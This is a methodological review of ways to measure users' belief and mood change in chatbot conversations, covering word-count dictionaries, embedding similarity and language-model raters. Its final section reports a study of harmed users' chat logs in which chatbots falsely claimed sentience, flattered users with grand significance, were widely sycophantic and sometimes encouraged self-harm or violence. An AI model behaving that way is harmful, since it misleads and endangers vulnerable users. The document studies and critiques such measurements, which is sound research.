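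To test changes within a person, researchers need several language samples from each person, each with its own measurement of the state. *The Language of Well-Being* has such data from 185 American students. For about a week, they wore a device that recorded 30 seconds of sound every nine and a half minutes. Four times a day, they reported how they had felt during the past hour. The researchers matched 1,579 of these reports with what the student had said around that time, an average of about 177 words per report.

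When students used more positive emotion words than usual, they did not report being happier than usual. The standardised coefficient, which can be read much like a correlation, was 0.00 (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.05). For negative words and negative emotion, it was 0.01. Research assistants who listened to the recordings did much better, with coefficients of 0.37 for positive emotion and 0.16 for negative emotion. They could hear the students' tone of voice, which LIWC does not analyse, but their success shows that the self-reports reflected something real. The total number of words a student spoke predicted happiness better (0.20) than any LIWC category did.

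*Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window Into…* (Kross, Verduyn and colleagues, 2019) found much the same on Facebook. In four studies, young adults reported their feelings throughout the day, and the emotion words in their posts neither predicted these reports nor followed from them. But judges' ratings of how emotional the posts were consistently predicted how people felt. The posts therefore contained information about feelings that the word counts missed, which is one reason to try a language model as a rater instead.

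Results for first-person pronouns differ between the two levels. Edwards and Holtzman's 2017 meta-analysis found that people who are more depressed say "I", "me" and "my" slightly more often, with a correlation of about 0.13. In *The Language of Well-Being*, however, students did not use these words more when they felt worse than usual (the coefficient was 0.00, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.06). The two findings are compatible, because feeling worse for an hour is different from being depressed. But the meta-analysis does not support using these words to track a user's mood from message to message.

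How much a person's language fluctuates might be more useful to measure than its average. In *Predicting Depression From Language-Based Emotion Dynamics* (2018), the average use of emotion words by 29 Facebook users was unrelated to how depressed they were. Users whose use of negative words varied more from one post to the next were more depressed, and the two measures shared 19% of their variation. With so few people, the true figure could be anywhere from about 1% to almost half.

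### A test in which something was made to change

The most encouraging evidence that word counts can track change comes from Schultheiss's work on implicit motives. These are preferences that people are not aware of, such as for having an impact on others (power) or for close relationships (affiliation). Psychologists usually measure them by asking people to write stories about pictures and having trained coders score the stories. Coding takes 20 to 30 minutes per person, so a computer could save a lot of work.

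Schultheiss first looked for LIWC categories that correlated with the coders' motive scores among 113 American and 100 German students. Few correlated above 0.35 with the score for a motive. He then combined several categories for each motive, for example by adding anger words and subtracting tentative words to estimate power. These combinations correlated with the coders' scores at between 0.35 and 0.52, but these figures are somewhat inflated because he chose the categories and their weights using the same students. The combinations also failed to distinguish the motives. Among the German students, the coders' scores for power and achievement correlated at only 0.14, but their LIWC scores correlated at 0.49.

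In a second study, 30 people wrote stories before and after watching half an hour of film. Ten saw the romance *The Bridges of Madison County*, ten saw the gangster film *The Godfather Part II*, and ten saw a documentary about the Amazon. The romance raised LIWC's affiliation score and lowered its power score, the gangster film did the opposite, and the documentary changed almost nothing. With the weights that worked best in the American sample, changes in LIWC's scores correlated with changes in the coders' scores at 0.45 for affiliation and 0.41 for power.

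This is the right kind of test for a measure of change, because people watched a film between writing the two samples of text. But the groups were tiny, and the difference between the two films' effects on the power score was not statistically significant. Another 30 people wrote their second stories half an hour after the film, and by then its effect was undetectable. A simpler explanation than a change in motives is that people who have just watched gangsters may write about violence because it is fresh in their minds. Similarly, a user who has just read a chatbot's argument may repeat its vocabulary without believing the argument.

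All of these studies test emotions or motives. None compares certainty words with how sure people say they are, the comparison that matters most for belief change. Moore and colleagues collected a new belief rating after every chatbot message, and with this method researchers could easily check whether a participant uses fewer tentative words than usual when their confidence rises.

### Chatbots that write in a style on purpose

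Researchers can also test whether LIWC detects a writer's intended style when they know what that style is. Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026), in *The Bots of Persuasion*, instructed GPT-4o to raise money for a wildlife charity in eight styles, each either optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and rational or emotional. The authoritative chatbots, for example, had to say "we" and avoid "I", and the optimistic ones had to use words from LIWC's own list of positive words. The researchers then generated 100 replies in each style and scored all 800 with LIWC.

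LIWC's tone score separated the optimistic chatbots from the pessimistic ones almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99. This is not very impressive, because the test is mostly of whether GPT-4o used the words it was told to use. The emotional chatbots used more emotion words (a correlation of 0.89). The rational ones used more numbers, but not more articles and prepositions, although they were instructed to.

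Authority was much harder to detect. The submissive chatbots used "I" more, but the clout score, which should capture authority, had a correlation with it of 0.65 that was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Certitude words had a weak negative correlation with authority (−0.36), where a positive one was expected, and all-or-none words had almost no correlation with it (−0.04).

These correlations look large for text data because they seem to compare eight averages instead of 800 replies. A correlation of 0.65 gives p = 0.08 with eight data points but would be highly significant with 800. Eight averages are too few to show that clout doesn't work. But each average draws on up to 5,000 words of deliberately exaggerated style, far more than most users type in a conversation, and clout still didn't clearly separate the two groups.

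The chatbots may also have contributed to the problem. When 193 people talked to them, 89% correctly said whether their chatbot was optimistic or pessimistic, but only 59% recognised whether it was authoritative or submissive. Of those who talked to an optimistic and submissive chatbot, fewer than a quarter noticed that it was submissive. Cheerfulness may sound confident, so a dictionary measure could also score a user as confident when they are cheerfully giving in to a chatbot.

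### Most messages are too short

Even a perfect word list would give noisy scores for individual chat messages, because they contain so few words. Suppose that 2% of the words a person uses are on the certainty list, and that each word is an independent draw. The probability that a 25-word message contains no certainty words is 0.98²⁵, or about 60%. A message with one certainty word scores 4%, so no message of this length can score the true rate of 2%.

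| Words of text | Expected matches | Chance of scoring zero | Standard error of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.5 | 60% | 2.8 points |
| 100 | 2 | 13% | 1.4 points |
| 500 | 10 | less than 0.01% | 0.6 points |
| 3,800 | 76 | practically none | 0.2 points |

Now suppose that the person becomes more certain and the rate rises from 2% to 3%, which is a large relative increase. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs this many words from before the change and as many again from after it:

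n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97) / (0.03 − 0.02)² ≈ 3,800

That is about 150 messages of 25 words on each side. The real number is higher, because words are not independent. Someone who has just written "definitely" is more likely to write it again, and people use more certainty words on some topics than on others. If this clustering doubles the variance of the score, the researcher needs 7,600 words on each side.

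A user who types ten messages of 25 words supplies only 125 words in each half of the conversation. The chance of detecting the same rise from 2% to 3% is then about 8%, barely above the 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed.

Short texts also limit how strongly a score can correlate with anything, just as errors in belief ratings do. Suppose a person's true rate varies around 2% with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The variance of the true rate is then 1, and chance adds about 7.8 when each message has 25 words. The score's reliability is therefore 1 / 8.8, or 0.11, and it can correlate with a perfectly measured criterion at no more than the square root of that, about 0.34.

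*The Language of Well-Being* used longer samples of speech, and on the same assumptions their ceiling would be about 0.69. The paper acknowledges that the small number of words may have weakened its results. But that can hardly explain why they are so weak, because dividing even the top of the confidence interval for positive emotion, 0.05, by 0.69 gives only 0.07.

### Words that are not the user's own

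LIWC counts every word in a user's message as if the user had written it and meant it. That assumption is often wrong in chatbot conversations, and some of the resulting errors are much larger than the effects researchers hope to find.

Pasted text is the most obvious problem. Suppose a woman pastes in a 500-word newspaper article containing 15 certainty words and adds a 25-word question containing none. Her message scores 15 / 525, or 2.9%, but all 15 words are the journalist's. People also paste the chatbot's own answers back to ask about them. The chatbot's phrases then count as theirs, which makes it look as if they have adopted its view and inflates measures of how similar their style is to the chatbot's.

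Instructions to an AI system can distort dictionary scores even when users write every word themselves. "Always answer in metric units and never use bullet points" scores 20% for certainty because two of its ten words are "always" and "never", but it only expresses how the user wants answers written.

Negation can reverse the meaning of a score. "I'm not absolutely sure" has four words, two of which are certainty words, so a statement of doubt scores 50% for certainty. Some dictionaries have rules for negation. VADER, one of the five that Munin and colleagues tested, treats "hardly annoyed" differently from "very annoyed". But it did no better than the other four at predicting how people felt in conversations.

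In role-play and fiction, "I" may refer to someone else. Schultheiss's students rarely used the first person in their stories, and those who used it more also used more quotation marks (correlations of 0.38 in the American sample and 0.20 in the German one), because they were mostly writing dialogue. If a user asks a chatbot to help with a novel about a lonely detective, LIWC will include words about the detective's loneliness in the user's score.

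An English dictionary also miscounts words in other languages. In German, "die" means "the" and "war" means "was", so an ordinary German sentence can look like a message about death and conflict. LIWC exists in at least 14 other languages, but scores from different versions are not comparable. In Schultheiss's study, American and German students wrote about the same six pictures, and certainty words made up 1.03% of the American stories and 2.06% of the German ones. A difference between the two languages or word lists is a more likely explanation than the German students being twice as certain.

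Researchers can fix some of this before they count anything. They can sort conversations by language, remove passages that repeat the chatbot's earlier replies, and set aside role-play. Long pasted passages are harder to identify, but researchers can easily calculate the scores with and without messages longer than, say, 200 words. If the result changes, it probably depends on text that users did not write.

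### The case for counting words anyway

People who use dictionaries know about most of these problems, but they have good reasons to keep counting words. One is that when a category score rises, a researcher can list the words responsible and check whether they make sense. The guide to LIWC's *Dictionary Workbench* recommends this because a few common words often account for most of a category's score. A researcher who found that "never" accounted for a rise in the certainty score could read the messages and discover that users were giving more instructions. The clout and authenticity scores lack this transparency because their formulas are secret.

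Another reason is reproducibility. The same version of LIWC always gives the same text the same score, whereas most of the language-model ratings that Krzemińska and colleagues tested were not stable. But Hunter and Grant point out in *Is LIWC reliable, efficient and effective for the analysis of large online datasets?* that greater reliability can mean less validity. For example, a program that counts "I'm not absolutely sure" as certainty will misclassify the phrase every time.

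The strongest argument for dictionaries is that they can be useful for large groups. Random errors cancel out when researchers average over enough people, so having few words from each person matters much less. Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014), in *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*, used data from millions of Facebook users and found that rain changed the emotional content of their posts. Nobody could have found this in one person's posts. A company could likewise compare users of two chatbot models and notice that one group had begun to write with more certainty.

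But averaging does not remove errors that all point in the same direction. When Kross and colleagues simulated adding more observations, emotion words eventually showed statistically significant relationships with people's feelings. In three of the six models, the relationship ran opposite to what theory predicts, so a large sample can make a misleading score look convincing.

The company comparing two models would face the same problem. If one model is better at summarising documents, its users will paste in more documents, and their certainty score may rise even if nobody has become more certain. Randomly assigning users to the models would not solve this, because the model causes the extra pasting. The company would have to remove the pasted text, then ask a sample of users in each group how sure they are.

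## Comparing texts as vectors: embedding measures and convergence between user and chatbot

A user who types "okay, you've talked me into it" has probably changed his mind, but a word count could easily miss it because those words are unlikely to be on a list of certainty words. Embedding measures can pick up such phrases because they compare the meaning of whole messages. They are good at identifying a message's topic, but much worse at identifying the writer's position on it.

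### From text to an angle

An embedding model learns from very large collections of writing which words occur in similar contexts, and gives texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The usual way to compare two vectors is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers, and |a| is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

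Real embeddings often have a thousand numbers or more, and no single number means anything on its own. Suppose instead that an embedding has only three, each with a clear meaning. The first measures how much the text is about cars. The second is positive if the text is about making and mending things, and negative if it is about shopping. The third is positive if the writer favours keeping an old car, and negative if they favour getting rid of it.

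| Text | Vector |
|---|---|
| "It is better to repair an old car" | (4, 1, 1) |
| "It is better to buy a new car" | (4, −1, −1) |
| "How do I make lentil soup?" | (0, 4, 0) |

The cosine between the two opinions about cars is (16 − 1 − 1) / (√18 × √18), or 0.78. The cosine between the first opinion and the soup question is 4 / (√18 × 4), or 0.24. The two opinions contradict each other, but they get a high score because they are both about cars.

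*The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point algebraically. It splits each vector into a part that represents the quality of interest and a part that represents everything else, such as topic, style and length. If the second part is much larger, it almost entirely determines the cosine.

Embedding models can match texts by topic but miss which side they take. Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, instructed three embedding models to find arguments for or against a claim. With the best model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, 39.7% of the results were on the right topic but the wrong side. Training on examples cut this error to 2%. But on another set of arguments, the same training raised the share of results that took the right side on the wrong topic from 5.6% to 12.9%. More varied training examples reduced this increase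 in the more powerful models.

### Similarity to a word list or a questionnaire

The simplest embedding measures compare a text with a description of the state a researcher is looking for. *Dictionaries and distributions* (2018) introduced distributed dictionary representations, which use the word lists of dictionary measures but do not count matches. A researcher averages the vectors of words such as "certain", "sure" and "definitely", then computes the cosine between this average and the vector of the text. A sentence such as "I have no doubts left" can therefore score high even though it contains no word on the list.

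Contextualized construct representations use questionnaire items instead of single words. *Surveying the Dead Minds* (2024) applies them to classical Chinese texts, whose authors can no longer be surveyed. To study belief change, a researcher might use items such as "I am sure that an old car is worth repairing".

Both methods give a score to every message, however short, but the scores are hard to interpret. In *From prediction to measurement*, Plank, Zlomuzica and colleagues compared three collections of texts with a depression questionnaire. The average cosine in each collection was between 0.77 and 0.83, with a standard deviation of only 0.02 or 0.03. Almost everyone scores around 0.8, so a score of 0.82 doesn't mean that someone is very depressed.

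Some of this similarity may come from the formal style in which psychologists write questionnaires. To remove it, researchers can also embed items that describe the absence of symptoms and subtract their average from the average of the symptom items. When Plank and colleagues did this, the average scores fell to between 0.02 and 0.09.

### Training on questionnaire scores

Researchers can also use a statistical model to learn which features of the embeddings matter. In *Natural language analyzed with AI-based transformers predict traditional subjective well-being measures*, Kjell, Sikström and colleagues (2022) asked 608 people to describe the harmony in their lives and their satisfaction with life, using about ten separate words and a short text for each. Participants then filled in a questionnaire about each. The researchers embedded the answers with BERT, an early language model, and fitted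 a regression to predict the questionnaire scores from a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers. For people left out of the fitting, the predictions correlated with the real scores at 0.85 for harmony and 0.80 for satisfaction.

These correlations are very high. The highest correlation one can expect with a questionnaire is the square root of its reliability, as with belief ratings, though the paper uses the reliability itself. For the harmony questionnaire, this limit is between 0.84 and 0.92, depending on the reliability estimate, so 0.85 is still close to it.

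The regression distinguished the two states much less well. Its predictions for harmony and satisfaction correlated at 0.96, while the questionnaire scores correlated at 0.85. Plank and colleagues explain that this kind of problem is likely because a regression will use anything that helps it predict the score, including signs of a person's gender, income or education. A regression trained to predict belief change could therefore learn to identify people who often change their minds, and give them high scores even after conversations that did not change their beliefs.

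### Answers to a direct question

Kjell and colleagues tested their method on answers to questions about the same states they wanted to predict. Someone who answers a question about harmony with "calm, balanced, content" has already given roughly the information that the harmony questionnaire collects. Ten separate words about harmony predicted the harmony score better than a text of about 70 words did (0.79 against 0.74).

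Predictions from text that people write for other purposes tend to be much weaker. *Building a profile of subjective well-being for social media users* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2017) reports a correlation of 0.36 for life satisfaction predicted from Facebook posts. The study used an older method without embeddings, which may explain part of the difference. Plank and colleagues offer a fairer comparison because they applied the same methods to three kinds of text. The last three columns of the table give the correlations with people's depression scores.

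| Text | People | Average words per person | Similarity to questionnaire | Similarity after subtracting opposite items | Trained regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of symptoms | 500 | 55 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Reddit posts | 80 | 19,848 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Intake answers at a clinic | 601 | 84 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.26 |

The Reddit users supplied about 360 times as many words as the people who described their symptoms, but every method worked less well on them. With only 80 users, the regression's 0.15 is not distinguishable from zero. The clinic patients were writing about their own psychological problems, which bear much more directly on a question about depression than most chatbot conversations do on a question about belief. The three groups also differed in language and in how ill they were, so the type of text may not be the only reason the results differed.

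A regression can also fail on a new kind of text. The regression trained on Reddit posts gave scores that correlated with the clinic patients' depression at only 0.07. The one trained on descriptions of symptoms did better, with correlations of 0.37 on Reddit and 0.19 at the clinic. For belief change, this suggests training a regression on answers to a direct question and then testing it on ordinary chats, where the correlation will probably be much lower.

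*Neural text embeddings in psychological research* (Teitelbaum and Simchon, 2025) therefore recommends using questionnaire items only for texts with similar content, such as answers to a related prompt. A researcher could have the chatbot ask users where they now stand, which would produce suitable text, but could also have it ask for a rating.

*Estimating Longitudinal Changes in Workday Happiness From Daily Report Texts Among Employees* is a closer precedent for research on belief change. It examines changes within each person, uses reports that employees were writing anyway, and tests a model trained at one company on the staff of another.

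### Movement between two opposed statements

For belief change, a more natural measure is whether a user's messages move from one side of a question to the other. A researcher writes a statement for each side, embeds both, and computes

shift = cos(last message − first message, statement for − statement against)

A shift of 1 means the messages moved exactly in the direction of the statement in favor, and −1 means they moved in the opposite direction. Subtracting one statement's vector from the other's removes what the statements have in common, such as being about cars.

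With the vectors in the first table, the axis from "buy" to "repair" is (4, 1, 1) − (4, −1, −1), or (0, 2, 2). Suppose the man with the old car begins with "I think I should get rid of the car" (4, 0, −1) and ends with "Then I'll keep the car" (4, 0, 1). His messages have moved by (0, 0, 2), so the shift is 4 / (2 × √8), or 0.71. It is less than 1 because the "buy" and "repair" statements also differ in how much they are about mending or shopping, while his messages do not.

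Now suppose he isn't persuaded and just asks for the soup recipe. His messages have moved by (−4, 4, 1), and the shift is (8 + 2) / (√33 × √8), or 0.62. Changing the subject scores almost as high as changing his mind, because cooking and repairing both involve making or mending something.

A negation can be just as misleading. "Then I won't keep the car" ought to have almost the same vector as his first message. But a model insensitive to negation might give it the vector (4, 0, 0.8), close to that of "Then I'll keep the car". The shift would then be 0.71, the same as if he had been persuaded, because a cosine depends only on the direction of a movement, not its size. For the same reason, a trivial change in wording can produce a very high score.

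Researchers can take the size of the movement into account by dividing only by the length of the axis. *Measuring Psychological States Through Semantic Projection* (Luongo, Marocco and Milano, 2026) scores single texts this way. In the example, the message from the persuaded man would score 1.41 and the negated one 1.27, but the soup recipe would score 3.54. This solves the problem with trivial changes but makes the problem with changes of topic much worse.

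Embedding models often mishandle negation. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about research funding, one with "may" and the other with "may very well". Their cosine similarity was 0.96, and negating one sentence raised it to 0.98. According to *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), most general-purpose embedding models fail even a simple test of negation. Hedges cause similar difficulties. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) tries to make models more sensitive to negation and hedging by training them on examples written by a large language model.

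How well an axis works on real text also depends on how researchers build and apply it. Luongo and colleagues analysed an existing dataset in which 145 people gave 247 sets of answers about whether they had been depressed or worried. They built one axis from opposed words such as "happy" and "sad". When participants described themselves by choosing words from a list, their scores correlated with a depression questionnaire at 0.87, after a correction for error in the questionnaire. When participants wrote a paragraph, the correlation was 0.13. Scoring each sentence separately and averaging the results raised it to 0.50.

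An axis built from whole questionnaire items did better on the paragraphs, at 0.59 for the whole paragraph and 0.79 for the average of its sentences. These items came from the questionnaire used as the criterion, but the sentence average still reached 0.76 with a different questionnaire. Researchers who want to score chat messages should therefore use full sentences as anchors and score long messages one sentence at a time.

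Luongo and colleagues also report that their method beat the dictionary VADER on the paragraphs by 0.22 to 0.28. The real advantage is probably smaller, because they took their method's best result from several axes and ways of combining sentences but tried VADER only once.

All these tests concern lasting moods or well-being, and none compares movement along an axis with a change in rated belief. *Measuring Psychological Constructs from Social Media Text* (2026) describes an axis score as an indicator of how strongly a text *expresses* a state, which is different from the state itself. A user who types "so your point is that repairing is cheaper?" has expressed the chatbot's position, but he may only be checking that he has understood it.

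### When users begin to sound like the chatbot

People in conversation tend to take up each other's words, grammar and style, which linguists call *linguistic alignment*. A user may therefore sound more and more like a chatbot without having begun to think like it.

Researchers can measure alignment between a user and a chatbot by taking the cosine between the vectors for their messages, or by comparing how often each uses certain kinds of words. Language style matching, a common score of the second kind, is the average of 1 − |p − q| / (p + q) over several categories of words, where p and q are the percentages of the user's and the chatbot's words that fall in a category. If pronouns make up 10% of the user's words and 6% of the chatbot's, the score for pronouns is 1 − 4/16, or 0.75. A score may be high because the user already wrote that way before the conversation began.

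*Mind the Style* (Derner, Kučera et al., 2026) tested whether users adapt to a chatbot's style. The researchers had 312 people ask a chatbot for directions to an embassy on a map, and randomly assigned them to a friendly version or a terse one that described the same route. The friendly version wrote longer messages and used more positive words, but the two groups of users did not differ measurably in either respect. Embeddings designed to capture style also did not show that users wrote more like their own version of the chatbot than like the other one, though the researchers point out that these embeddings may have been too insensitive.

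By contrast, the chatbot's word use correlated with the user's in 15 of 37 LIWC categories, after a correction for the number of tests. The correlations were strongest for words about work (0.43) and numbers (0.39), and the correlation for conjunctions was negative (−0.23).

These correlations don't show that users copied the chatbot. Someone who asks "is it two streets or three?" will probably get an answer with a number in it, so the chatbot may have been following the user. Both sides were also discussing the same map, and users who got further along the route will have mentioned different landmarks. Derner and colleagues present the LIWC results as a description of the language, not as a test of whether users adapted.

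A chatbot can influence what people do without making them sound much like it. In this study, the chatbot's style didn't broadly change how people wrote, but the friendly version made users more satisfied with the conversation and more likely to find the embassy (76%, compared with 62% for the terse version).

### Borrowed words

Users can also borrow a chatbot's words without changing any belief. Scheinberg, Kahsay and colleagues (2026), in *What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?*, recorded 78 university students of German as they compared pictures of a haunted house, once with a classmate and once with a voice AI. Before each conversation, the students described a picture on their own, which gave the researchers a record of words each student already used. They counted a word as taken up only if the partner said it first and it was not in the student's earlier vocabulary.

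The AI introduced about 80 new words per conversation, compared with about 36 for classmates. Students adopted 9.3% of the AI's new words and 16.2% of their classmates'. After controlling for the number of new words introduced and how much the student spoke, the researchers found no reliable difference in adoption between the two types of partner.

However, students reused more grammatical constructions, such as a particular noun with the right form of "the", from the AI than from a classmate. This held even when the researchers looked only at the partner's 15 most recent constructions (5.2 reused with the AI, 3.2 with a classmate). The AI spoke in complete, regular sentences, which were probably easier to imitate than a classmate's fragments.

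Some of this uptake may not be imitation. Scheinberg and colleagues acknowledge that a student who says "carpet" after the AI has said it may simply be looking at a carpet. Even when students do imitate the AI, it is a sign that they are learning German, not that they have been persuaded of anything.

Users can borrow a chatbot's words while disagreeing with it. If the man with the car types "The repair won't cost only 900 euros, and this fault does come back", he uses most of the chatbot's vocabulary to reject its case. If he types "Fine, I'll keep it", he concedes the point but repeats almost nothing. A similarity score would probably rank the first message as closer to the chatbot's position.

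Cosine similarity also doesn't show which side changed. A sycophantic chatbot may adopt the user's opinions and phrases, so the two become more similar even though the user hasn't changed. Researchers can partly separate the two directions of influence by comparing each side's later messages with the other's earlier ones.

### Controls

Researchers can estimate how much similarity comes from the conversation itself by comparing each user's messages with a chatbot's messages from someone else's conversation. The other conversation should be on the same topic. In an invented example where users discuss repairing old cars, their messages have an average cosine of 0.72 with their own chatbot's messages, 0.41 with a chatbot's messages from a random conversation, and 0.69 with a chatbot's messages from another conversation about repairing old cars. The random comparison would suggest an alignment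 effect of 0.31, but 0.28 of that comes from the topic. The remaining 0.03 might only reflect details such as the price of the repair.

A baseline sample of the user's own language on the same topic is also useful. Without one, a researcher cannot tell whether the user adopted the chatbot's vocabulary or already had it. Scheinberg and colleagues had the students' solo descriptions, and participants in a chatbot study could write a paragraph about the question before the conversation starts.

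The first step in checking an axis is to test its anchors on sentences whose positions are obvious. "I'll keep it" and "I won't get rid of it" should fall on one side and "I won't keep it" on the other, with the soup recipe near the middle. Li and colleagues, in *The Proxy Presumption*, also recommend including borderline cases and having experts check which words seem to drive the scores. An axis that fails on the obvious sentences is not worth trying on real conversations, though passing doesn't show that it tracks belief.

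Li and colleagues also propose correcting each score with a neutral version of the same text. A language model rewrites the message to remove the opinion but keep the topic, and the researcher subtracts the rewritten message's score from the original's. In the car example, using the scores that take size into account, the man's first message gets a corrected score of −0.71 and "Then I'll keep the car" gets 0.71, so being persuaded still counts as a movement of 1.41. The soup question contains no opinion to remove, so its corrected score is zero.

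This is a big improvement, but going from −0.71 to zero still counts as half a conversion, so researchers would have to leave out messages that express no opinion. If a language model can find the opinion in a message and remove it, it can probably also identify which side the opinion is on. The embedding would then mainly be useful for cutting costs, for example by finding the few conversations about old cars among millions.

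## Having a language model rate transcripts, and turning its flags into rates

A word list counts "I'm not absolutely sure" as certainty, and an embedding can place "I won't keep the car" next to "I'll keep the car". Large language models seldom make these mistakes because they process the whole sentence in context. Researchers now use them to rate collections of chats far too large for people to read, and OpenAI has run similar classifiers to find emotional uses of ChatGPT. Researchers usually report a rate, such as the share of conversations in which a chatbot may have distorted a user's beliefs. The model's errors affect that rate, and when such cases are rare, one mistake in every two thousand conversations can make it meaningless.

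### From a rubric to a rate

A rubric first defines what the model should look for. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) uses one with 28 codes for behaviors such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to be sentient. (The belief-tracing study by Moore, Goodman and colleagues is a different paper.) Each code has a description and up to 12 examples each of messages that match and messages that don't. The code for suicidal thoughts includes "I want to die" but excludes "I died laughing", song lyrics and documents addressed to someone else. Excluding lyrics and such documents helps the model separate the user's own words from other text in the message, which word counts can't do.

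If there are too many conversations for the main model to rate, a cheaper model can first screen out the clearly irrelevant ones. Moore and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash one message at a time, with the three messages before it as context. The model had to explain its judgment, quote the relevant words, and give a score from 0 to 10. The quotations let a researcher check what a score is based on.

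A cutoff turns the scores into flags. The researchers used a cutoff of 7 for most codes. They used 9 for codes concerning violence and self-harm because a higher cutoff produces fewer false alarms, though it also misses more real cases. They ran the model at a setting that makes its output partly random, so a message near the cutoff might be flagged on one run and not on the next.

People then label a sample without seeing the model's labels. Comparing the two sets of labels gives the model's *sensitivity*, the share of real cases it flags, and its *specificity*, the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged. To get a rate, most researchers divide the number of flags by the number of messages or conversations. The result equals the true rate only if missed cases and false alarms are equal in number.

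### Nineteen users and 391,562 messages

Moore and colleagues' logs came from 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that using chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Some had answered a survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support group. The logs contained 4,761 conversations, and one person accounted for 31% of the messages. Where the researchers could identify the chatbot, it was mostly GPT-4o, which is now well out of date.

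Averaged across participants, 15.5% of users' messages endorsed a delusion. Chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages and ascribed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5%. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, chatbots discouraged self-harm in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages at the same point. People already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to turn romantic, so this doesn't show that romance kept them talking.

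To check the labels, the researchers took ten messages that the model had matched to each code and ten random ones, 560 in all. Three people labelled each message, and the majority decided. The model agreed with the majority on 77.9% of messages, but some of this agreement is due to chance. Two raters who each say "no" to 95% of messages at random will agree about 90% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

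kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The model labeled 53.4% of the sample "yes" and the human majority labeled 34.1% "yes", so the agreement expected by chance is 0.534 × 0.341 + 0.466 × 0.659, or 0.489. With observed agreement of 0.779, kappa is (0.779 − 0.489) / (1 − 0.489), or about 0.57 (the paper reports 0.566).

The three people agreed with one another at 0.613 on a version of kappa for more than two raters, which the researchers call comparable to the model's agreement with the majority of the three. This comparison slightly favors the model, because the majority of three people is a steadier standard than any one of them. It would be fairer to compare the model with a person also scored against a majority of others.

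The figures also differ greatly between codes:

| What the code looks for | Flags people confirmed | Kappa, model and people | Kappa among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| User expresses isolation | 9 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| User expresses suicidal thoughts | 8 of 10 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| User endorses a delusion | 8 of 12 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Chatbot facilitates violence | 3 of 10 | 0.30 | 0.88 |
| Chatbot ascribes grand significance | 4 of 13 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
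| Chatbot expresses platonic affinity | 1 of 6 | 0.03 | 0.11 |

Low agreement between the model and people can have different causes. People agreed well with each other about whether a chatbot was facilitating violence, so a better model or prompt might fix the model's errors there. They hardly agreed about grand significance or platonic affinity, which suggests that those definitions are too vague for anyone to apply, and a stronger model would not fix that.

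Half of the messages in the sample were chosen because the model had flagged them, so the random half is a better guide to the rates. In the random half, the model flagged 49 of 280 messages, and people confirmed only 19 of those. People also found six positives that the model had missed, for a total of 25. Averaged across the codes, the model's rates may therefore be about twice as high as human readers would find.

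For two sensitive codes, researchers read every flagged message. They confirmed 69 of 81 flags (85%) for suicidal thoughts but only 82 of 133 (62%) for violent thoughts. The code for violent thoughts had done better in the small sample, with 8 of 10 flags confirmed, but that result is compatible with a true share anywhere from 44% to 97%. A sample of this size is too small to give a precise estimate of any single code's accuracy.

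The researchers did not read every flag for the chatbots' replies. This weakens one of the paper's most alarming findings, that chatbots encouraged violence in a third of cases after users expressed violent thoughts. People confirmed 3 of 10 flags for the code behind this figure. The code may be more accurate immediately after a violent message, but the real share could be well below a third.

The paper also contradicts itself on this point. The introduction and a chart give a third, while the main text gives 17%. The lower figure may be a slip, because the chart gives 16.7% as the share of cases in which chatbots *discouraged* violence. Other figures vary too:

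- Sycophancy appears in more than 80% of chatbot messages in one place and more than 70% in another.
- Agreement on whether a chatbot misrepresents its abilities is 0.08 in the text and 0.25 in the detailed results.
- All 19 users express romantic interest in one passage, but only 15 in another. Fifteen is the number who did so in at least five messages, which probably explains the difference.

A larger limitation is the lack of a comparison group. Everyone in the study reported harm, and the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion. Chatbots affirmed the user in 65% of their messages, but they might do so nearly as often when helping someone plan a holiday. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the behaviours they coded also occur in harmless conversations. They say the codes describe what happened to these users and cannot be used to classify a conversation as delusional.

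### When every reader is wrong

Even perfect agreement between a model and human readers, a kappa of 1, would not show that either is right about the user. When the man with the old car types "You're right, I hadn't thought of that", three people and a language model might all label it as belief change. They would all be wrong if he agreed only to move on to the soup. The human readers work from the same transcript as the model, so their labels can't be used to check for anything the transcript leaves out.

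The only way to check a model's ratings is to compare them with something the user reports or does. Heffner, Qin and colleagues did this for mood in *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025). They asked 334 people to have three conversations of about five minutes each with a GPT-4 chatbot, on subjects such as gratitude, regret and depression. Another 193 people wrote short journal entries instead. After each conversation or entry, people rated their current happiness from 0 to 100. Separate instances of GPT-4 rated the emotional tone of the texts from 0 to 10.

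The researchers predicted happiness from the tone of a user's first message, compared with a neutral score of 5, and from how much the tone of later messages differed from the first. The first message had the greatest weight (2.20), followed by the last (0.97). The weight for the messages in between was 0.55 and not clearly different from zero. The researchers fitted these weights to the chats and applied them to the journals, where the predictions had a correlation of 0.47 with people's average happiness.

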